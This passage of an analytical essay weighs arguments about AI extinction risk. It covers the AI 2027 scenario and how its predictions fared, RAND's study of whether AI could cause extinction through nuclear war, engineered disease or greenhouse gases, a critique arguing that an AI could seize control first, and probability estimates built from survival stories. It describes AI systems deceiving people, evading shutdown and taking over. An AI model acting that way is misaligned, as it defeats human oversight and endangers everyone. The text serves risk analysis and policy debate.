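But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action, or failure to act, could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, so this possibility shouldn't affect most decisions. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned or that suit what we already believe, and he proposes two tests.

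To apply the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. If people worry that armies will attack with insect-sized flying robots, somebody can reply that the same robots could gather intelligence and so help prevent wars. Hansson doesn't say which side is right, but he thinks the test forces both to examine their assumptions. If the two effects matter equally, the counterargument only cancels the original argument and doesn't show that we should go ahead.

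The test of alternative causes is whether the bad result would be just as plausible without the action. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Since almost any useful new technology could do the same, that fear isn't a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

The argument against the visitor pulling the trigger passes both tests, because pulling it offers no comparable benefit and he is very unlikely to be shot if he puts the pistol down. For arguments that pass, Hansson suggests asking whether the possible effect is new, whether it is limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that is in balance. These criteria help to decide which possibilities deserve attention, but they don't show how probable those possibilities are.

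### What *AI 2027* claimed

The best-known recent scenario about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 the company has AI that programs better than any human, and superintelligence follows within months. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain races against China and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humanity survives.

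Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the scenario their "best guess" and said they were aiming for accurate predictions. They also called it one of many possible futures and admitted that they had set themselves an "impossible task". In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Those statements are compatible. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, even though human-level AI probably won't arrive then.

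The story is so detailed that its exact sequence of events is extremely improbable, so it is better to ask which of its steps have support from outside the story. In April 2027, for example, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell what goals their AI has. The company decides that its methods seem to work well enough and puts the burden of proof on "any naysayers to justify their naysaying". This step is believable because NASA's managers did much the same before the Challenger launch. The other steps need outside support too, and it is harder to find for the claim that the AI would want to kill people.

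Kokotajlo and his co-authors said the scenario wasn't a recommendation, but other people can use it as a mere possibility argument for slowing down. An opponent might reply that superhuman AI could also cure most diseases. That reply probably fails Hansson's requirement that the opposite effect matter at least as much, since slowing down would delay the cures while extinction would be permanent.

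Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is a better reply. If one company pauses, a less careful rival might build the AI that kills everyone. That outcome is just as bad, and it isn't obviously less plausible in a story where Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. I think this defeats the argument for one company stopping alone, at least without better evidence about what its rivals would do. It is a much weaker reply to an agreement that binds all the companies.

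The test of alternative causes removes some of the story's more dramatic parts. Countries could steal each other's secrets or fight over Taiwan without advanced AI, so we learn little about AI in particular from those possibilities. But an AI system could take control from humanity only if somebody built one. Such a takeover would also be new and have no obvious limits in space or time, so by Hansson's criteria the possibility deserves serious attention.

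### How its predictions fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues made dated predictions that anyone can check, unlike the expert who says that somebody will eventually guess your password. For instance, they predicted that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026 and that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington late that year.

The scenario's authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project, graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

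| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

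Overall, they judged that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by giving each category of prediction equal weight, and a simple average of the individual predictions would have been 75%. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI could do was growing at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace a corrected graph would show.

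People who grade their own predictions are tempted to be generous, although 65% isn't a flattering grade. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an unaffiliated project, gives each prediction a status and states what would change that status, which makes it harder to revise the criteria later.

The authors also use their grades to lengthen the timetable. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it means a missed date only delays the scenario. Events would have to go in a different direction altogether to refute it.

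Some early critics have softened. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who worked with the models behind the scenario before publication, thought it farfetched because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been a little too optimistic. So the fact that a scenario seemed farfetched was poor evidence that it was wrong, at least about the pace of progress.

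The scenario's writers came to expect slower progress as 2025 went on, then changed their minds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the world was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was now November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030, even though they had worked on the same model with the same evidence.

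In November, the world seemed to be ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a speedup the scenario had predicted for five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

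That is a large change to base mainly on one report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

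Other data count against the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures on the tasks that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so Anthropic could be further ahead, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any forecast that treats benchmark tasks as ordinary work.

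Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that growth in the computing power used for experiments could also explain Anthropic's speed. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but did not rule this out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to experiment with. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. People who doubt that superintelligence is near often accept that it does, but expect progress to slow in fields where data are harder to collect.

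The same limit applies to most of the scenario's successful predictions. They concern revenue, test scores and the speed of research, while the catastrophe also depends on an AI system having hostile goals, hiding them and being able to defeat every human defence. Suppose the scenario had two early steps about the pace of progress, each with a 90% chance, and three later steps about the catastrophe, each with a 30% chance. The whole scenario would have a probability of about 2.2%, which would rise only to 2.7% if both early steps came true.

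## The RAND study of human extinction by AI

In May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tested a universal claim about scenarios. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who studies technology and national security there, found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries than AI, and he proposed a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. He wrote the report with Lathrop and Moon.

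The RAND team didn't try to estimate the probability of extinction. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, notes that forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. His team doubted that such numbers were much use for making policy or reducing risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, make a similar complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They point out that a government can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability. They would rather use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

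Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all. Their hypothesis is a null hypothesis that presumes safety, although they did not test it statistically. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI could cause human extinction.

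The RAND study considered only the death of every human, so it excluded a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. It also examined only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

The first limit avoids a common confusion. People who talk about AI "doom" sometimes mean extinction and sometimes something less, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs a separate argument, because even an unprecedented disaster doesn't automatically kill people who live far apart in very different conditions. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. But the limit means that the study can't reassure anyone who worries that AI might kill half of humanity.

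The second limit makes sense if AI turns out to be unable to cause human extinction, because then nobody has to predict what AI will want. But the probability that AI deliberately causes extinction is the probability that it tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. If success is unlikely but possible, the probability that AI tries still matters, and the study doesn't estimate it.

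### The three cases

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential threats.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer writes that if AI somehow launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. Humans live in too many places for the warheads to hit everyone directly, and there are too few to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that probably wiped out the dinosaurs.

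The meteor is the least convincing part of this argument, since a smaller disaster might still be big enough. (Then again, plenty of small animals survived the meteor, and none of them had canned food.)

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could take control without authorisation. The RAND team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction in any of these ways.

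Disease was harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of about 8.2 billion people, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of them, so it would have to reach almost everybody. If only one person in 1,000 escaped infection, 8.2 million people would survive no matter how lethal it was. But the survivors would also need to find each other, and at 99.99% lethality, a city of a million people would have about 100 left.

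The team nevertheless judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. They thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so AI would need another way to kill them. According to the passages in The Sociable, the researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

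In the third case, the team found that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would leave humans nowhere to live. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but it would be hard to manufacture that much without international monitors noticing.

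### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. All four are required, the last because killing the remaining survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

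Having four requirements gives less protection if they tend to be met together, as they probably do. An AI that could take over chemical plants would probably also be good at persuading people and at hiding its actions. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met by some future AI, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If they always came together, it would be 50%. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

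The fourth requirement, surviving without humans, may not apply to every case. The Sociable gives a separate list of minimum requirements for the greenhouse-gas scenario, and this one isn't on it. That seems right, since the gases would keep warming the planet whether or not the AI was still running. An AI that depends on people to run its power stations may be unable to kill the survivors of a pandemic, but that dependence wouldn't necessarily save anyone from the gases. It might give the AI a reason not to release them, but that affects whether the AI would try to cause extinction rather than whether it could.

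The claim that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction also depends on the three cases. Vermeer says none of them could happen by accident, which is believable because each involves overcoming determined human resistance. But that doesn't show that extinction always requires an actor who wants it. Humans have wiped out many species they had nothing against. An AI might do the same to humans as a side effect of some huge project, and the study didn't examine that possibility.

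### What could have refuted the hypothesis

A single working scenario would refute the hypothesis, just as a single white raven would refute Popper's example, "all ravens are black". Having such a clear test is a strength, because sceptics about AI risk often say only that they find extinction far-fetched, which makes it hard to know what would change their minds.

The word "conclusively" makes refutation much harder. It could mean that the method described would certainly kill everybody if someone carried it out, which chemists and climate scientists could investigate today. Or it could mean that an AI would certainly be able to carry out the method. Nobody can show this about an AI that doesn't exist yet, however dangerous it turns out to be. On the second reading, the hypothesis is falsifiable in principle, but it might not be falsified until shortly before everyone died.

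The study also covered only three methods. Suppose there were 20 methods worth considering and four of them would work. Researchers who picked three at random would miss all four about 49% of the time. The RAND team instead chose threats that people already considered among the worst, so the failure of all three would be stronger evidence than the failure of three random methods. But there are many other proposals. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort a long list of them and argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI capability.

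However, the small sample is a problem only for someone who wants to use the study as reassurance. A single method that works would refute the hypothesis, and the team could not rule out two of the three they examined. If anything, we should expect some of the methods they left out to be hard to rule out too.

Judging each method separately also leaves out their combined effect. Suppose two disasters each spare one person in 10,000. Each would leave about 820,000 people alive, so neither would cause extinction on its own. If the survivors of each were a random selection, only about 82 people would survive both. The real number would probably be much higher, because the same remote islands and research stations would tend to escape both disasters, but we can't work out how much higher from the separate results.

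According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers acknowledged that a capable adversary might realistically combine several methods. They also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so an attack that humanity survived could still lead to its extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, based on a series of expert meetings, likewise describes AI risk as arising from interactions between fields such as biology, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. A finding that nuclear weapons alone wouldn't kill everyone is therefore a poor reason to leave them out of the analysis.

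### Did the hypothesis survive?

In the report, the team called the greenhouse-gas scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". These statements, both quoted in The Sociable, are consistent only if we distinguish the two meanings of "conclusively".

The team seems to have found a counterexample to its hypothesis if the question is whether the method would kill everyone. It didn't disprove the hypothesis on whether AI could conclusively carry out the method, but mainly because the standard for disproving it was so demanding. The researchers apparently didn't identify an obstacle that would stop every future AI, and they couldn't say what role AI would play.

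The scenario partly fails Hansson's test of alternative causes, since a group of people with enough factories could do the same thing. But hardly any human organisation wants to kill every human, including its own members, and an AI might be able to pursue that goal without depending on the people it was killing. If so, AI would add an actor willing and able to use a method that already exists. We can't judge from the study how likely that is, because the team set aside the question of whether AI would try.

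The study is best read as weakening the hypothesis without clearly refuting it. The public article gives a different impression. Vermeer writes that disproving the hypothesis would mean AI might be a real extinction threat, but he never says whether his team disproved it, and he doesn't mention a "potential falsification". He says that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone, and the subtitle says that "a little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy".

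Parts of the article's body are no softer than the report. Its description of the greenhouse gases is blunt, and near the end Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could kill us all. But an earlier version had the question of what to do if extinction is a "plausible" outcome of AI development, and the version now on Scientific American's website has "possible" instead. Almost anything is possible, so this small change makes the danger easier to dismiss.

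ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* went further, with the headline "AI probably won't kill us all". The study does not support "probably", because the team declined to estimate a probability, and even a method that is very hard to carry out can be likely to succeed eventually if a capable enough actor keeps trying.

"Cannot rule out" doesn't give us a probability either, since it could describe a risk of one in a billion or one in three. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, uses nearly the same phrase about human extinction in general. Someone who presumes safety will take it to mean that the researchers looked hard and found nothing definite, while someone who presumes danger will take it to mean that even sceptics couldn't exclude extinction.

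### Reversing the null

If the team had instead started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a barrier that conclusively prevents extinction, they would have presumed danger and needed to find a barrier that worked.

| Finding | "No scenario is conclusively an extinction threat" | "No barrier conclusively prevents extinction" |
|---|---|---|
| All existing nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors | Keep the null | Keep the null: the barrier is only probable and blocks one method |
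| The team can't rule out extinction by engineered disease | Keep the null | Keep the null: isolation might not save enough people |
| Powerful greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable, but AI's role is unclear | Possibly reject the null | Keep the null: monitoring might fail |
| An AI would need four capabilities | Keep the null | Keep the null: somebody could build an AI with all four |

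If the null hypothesis were reversed, the same three cases would support the headline "Researchers fail to find anything that would guarantee humanity's survival". The evidence would be unchanged, but the burden of conclusive proof would fall on those who claim that humanity would survive.

A study that can't reject either of two opposing hypotheses, like the chatbot test with 50 requests, hasn't established much about which is right. But it can still be useful. The RAND team showed where the obstacles are, and that some are much stronger than others.

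The reversed hypothesis would also be unfair if it required a single barrier to stop every route. Arms control might block one route, pandemic surveillance another and chemical monitoring a third. Together they could protect people even if none would be enough alone, just as several methods of attack might succeed together where each would fail alone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend examining each route along with the barriers that could interrupt it. Blocking a necessary step reduces the risk from that route, but anyone assessing the total risk must also consider the alternative routes and the weaknesses that several of them share.

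The most promising single barrier is AI's dependence on people. The RAND team wrote of the pandemic scenario that, at present, the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. That is good evidence that a current AI could not finish such an attack, but much weaker evidence that an AI with capable robots could not, and it is no evidence that people would keep AI dependent on them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort responses to an AI already out of human control, including a global internet shutdown. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that none was reliable.

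### Losing control before losing lives

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such risks, thought the team had studied the wrong kind of attack. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* first objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would stick to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The Observatory called it "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology" for them to try to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

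A reader who defended RAND replied that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a method the team had missed. Critics have that burden if the null hypothesis is that no scenario leads to extinction, but if it is that some scenario does, the RAND team has to explain why examining three methods is enough.

The Observatory's second objection is better because it identifies something the team missed. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory calculates that gaining control of the country took the deaths of roughly 0.01% of its population. An AI might need to kill even fewer people if it could manipulate what they believe or hire them.

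Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. Most of the obstacles in the RAND study exist only while humans are in charge. An AI that ran the world's governments could order people to build a chemical industry and tell them it was for something else, with no need to hide it from inspectors. Isolated communities would also be less of an obstacle, because the AI could spend centuries finding them.

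Rotterdam is a better example of how quickly people can surrender than of what happens afterwards. The bombing followed days of fighting against an invading army, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch survived the occupation and regained their independence after five years, with outside help. If an AI controlled every country, nobody outside would be left to help, so the comparison is too optimistic in that respect. But the Observatory still needs a reason to think the AI would want to kill the people it controlled.

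The defence of the narrow scope is partly right. The RAND team openly chose to study direct methods of extinction, and they shouldn't be faulted for leaving out indirect ones. But Vermeer's conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill us all, covers indirect methods too. A weaker claim would be closer to what the team found, namely that it would be very hard for AI to kill us all by one of these three methods while we were still in charge.

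The Observatory overreached too. It said that RAND's mistakes invalidated the conclusion, and it called for the team to redo the analysis. But it also admitted that its own scenario was speculative and that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove it. It showed that RAND had left out an important route, but not that the route would work. It also praised the team for studying what AI could do instead of what it would want, since an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious person even if it had no bad goals.

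The Observatory also found the report more worrying than the article. The team judged two of the three routes to nuclear war to be serious risks, and excluded them as extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everybody. Someone concerned about catastrophe, and not just extinction, would see those risks as the main finding.

### The argument against a halt

Vermeer ends by arguing that the possibility of extinction doesn't mean we should shut AI development down as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown is appropriate only if we don't care much about AI's benefits, and that we shouldn't give those up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

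None of this follows from the three scenarios. Applying the cost-based threshold requires the probability of extinction and the cost of a halt, and the team estimated neither.

"Highly uncertain" might mean that the probability is low, or that nobody knows what it is. Vermeer's argument depends on the first meaning, but the study supports only the second. If he infers the first from the second, he commits what Scott Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy.

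The probability of extinction that would justify halting AI depends heavily on how many lives safe AI would save. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that extinction would kill 8 billion people, and that a permanent halt would remove the danger but prevent safe AI from saving 80 million lives. The halt would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above about 1%. If safe AI would have saved a billion lives, the threshold would be about 11%. If a pause were enough to remove the danger, and only 8 million lives were lost to the delay, the threshold would be about 0.1%. The forecasts Vermeer mentions range from 0 to 10%, so they all lie below the 11% threshold but fall on both sides of the other two.

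So Vermeer could be right to oppose a permanent halt if AI's benefits are enormous. But to show this, he would have to estimate those benefits and compare them with the kind of probability he distrusts. He is wrong that only people who care little about the benefits could support a halt. Someone can badly want to get to Australia and still refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would lower the thresholds. It also leaves out the possibility that a halt would fail or that AI would prevent some other catastrophe, either of which would raise the thresholds. People will disagree about all of these factors. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because their values, constraints and attitudes to risk differ.

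Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, began with the opposite presumption in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published in the same month as the RAND study. They wrote that the default course of AI development had "an unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to extinction. They wanted governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. Vermeer's argument from AI's benefits has little force against building that capability, because building it would sacrifice far fewer of those benefits than using it would.

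Vermeer also remained interested in AI getting out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report he co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. People can prepare for such an attack without believing that it is likely or that it would end in extinction.

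Vermeer's other recommendations depend much less on the null hypothesis than his rejection of a halt does. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research. Someone who presumes that AI is safe can support the first three because humans might misuse the same weapons, chemicals and pathogens. They can support the fourth because safety research also prevents smaller and more certain harms. People who presume that AI is dangerous would also support all four, but would want further measures.

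## Probability estimates and survival arguments

The RAND team declined to estimate the probability of extinction. Many other people do estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which they call their "p(doom)". Someone who says 3% has neither accepted the danger nor dismissed it, but their estimate still depends on a burden of proof. Their prior, or starting probability, sets that burden, because a lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach the same estimate.

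### The burden inside a prior

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a system is dangerous, and a worried person thinks there is a 10% chance. Both then see a test result that they agree is ten times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × 10

The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The worried person's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. They agree about the evidence and neither made a mistake, but only the worried person now thinks the system is probably dangerous.

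Suppose they also agree that wrongly permitting the system would be 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, so that both would restrict it above a 1% probability of danger. Before the test, the worried person wants to restrict the system, and only evidence at least 11 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one would change her mind. The sceptic wants to permit it, and only evidence at least slightly more than 10 times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one would change his. The test result falls just short of that. So each has an implicit default and standard of proof.

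So a prior needs a defence as much as a presumption does, and some published priors are hard to defend. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards. The most widely discussed method that uses no evidence about any particular hazard is the "doomsday argument". One version is that if we are a random sample of all the humans who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the first few percent. People have used such arguments to put the chance of human extinction at less than 2.5% within 5,100 years, but also at 20% within a century. Beard and colleagues rate the method very low on rigour but think it can still help people choose a prior.

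### Asking how humanity would survive

Another way to estimate a probability is to combine estimates of its components, which at least lets other people see where they disagree. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four "survival stories", each a way that one of the premises could turn out to be false.

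| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving quickly and attracts a lot of talent and money |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity | AI and humans may compete for resources, and humans will try to control AI |
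| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity | The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is

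0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If each has only a 10% chance, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's views:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
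| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because their differences on each story multiply. Cappelen and colleagues still conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that each story faces difficulties serious enough that nobody should be as confident as the strong optimist. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save us has to give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working to keep the probability of doom at or below 5%.

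These figures aren't directly comparable with most others, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as doom.

"AI Survival Stories" acknowledges that its method puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising stories about its destruction. The arithmetic doesn't require this, because "alignment has a 30% chance of succeeding" and "alignment has a 70% chance of failing" are the same claim. But the wording of the question can affect people's answers when they have little evidence. Suppose someone gives a probability of 20% to any claim that nobody has made a good case for, and that doom requires all four survival stories to fail. If we ask her whether each story will succeed, her answers imply a probability of doom of 0.8⁴, or 41%. If we ask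 her whether each story will fail, they imply 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Even if every answer is 50%, the estimate depends on how the argument is divided. Four survival stories at 50% give a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, while the original two premises at 50% each give 25%. A fifth story at 50% would lower the figure to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding "other survival stories" but see no obvious reason why doing so would justify strong optimism. Their method overstates the danger if it leaves out a route to survival, just as a developer's safety case fails if it leaves out a route to catastrophe.

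Estimates for the later survival stories can also easily be too optimistic. Oversight matters only once AI has become extremely powerful and acquired goals that threaten us. If that lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 20%, the moderate optimist's probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 10%.

### When surviving one danger isn't enough

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh agrees that the method shifts the burden of proof onto those confident that humanity will survive, and considers this an advantage. Her main objection is that the method overlooks gradual risks. She uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as someone deliberately starting a nuclear war, and accumulative ones, which gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down.

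Vredenburgh compares accumulative risks to financial crises. Banks that depend on each other hold less and less cash in reserve, and the system copes with each shock until one makes it collapse, even though no single bank meant to wreck the economy. If companies, governments and armies all come to rely on AI in the same way, a catastrophe might not require an extremely powerful AI.

In that case, a technical plateau wouldn't guarantee survival. The moderate optimist gives a plateau a 50% chance and assumes humanity is then safe. If there were a 4% chance of gradual collapse after a plateau, that would add two percentage points to the probability of doom. Vredenburgh doesn't show that such a collapse is likely, but her objection means a survival story has to cover more than how we avoid being killed by a superintelligence.

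Gradual risks also make it harder to learn from accidents. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is the most promising way to get a ban on dangerous AI research. But a society that is slowly becoming more fragile may not have one until it is too late, and the lack of serious accidents would look reassuring in the meantime.

Vredenburgh adds that the burden of proof can depend on how many decisions we judge at once. Suppose each new AI system adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who restricts only systems that add more than 1% would approve every one, but after 1,000 of them the total risk would be about 10%. Someone who judged the series as a whole would restrict it, even if they agreed with the regulator about each release.

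### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

If so much depends on a prior, it matters whether argument and evidence can change it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, with money as an incentive. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

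Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. So the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and asked them to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

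Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said the reason was the public and political response to AI, not anything the sceptics had said. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

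The institute picked only 22 people, all of whom strongly disagreed, so we can't infer from the study how often argument changes people's minds in general. The study is better evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's reasons and still give probability estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

### What they disagreed about

The participants also said how they would react to various events before 2030. These are some of the median estimates of the risk by 2100:

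| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Researchers find a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

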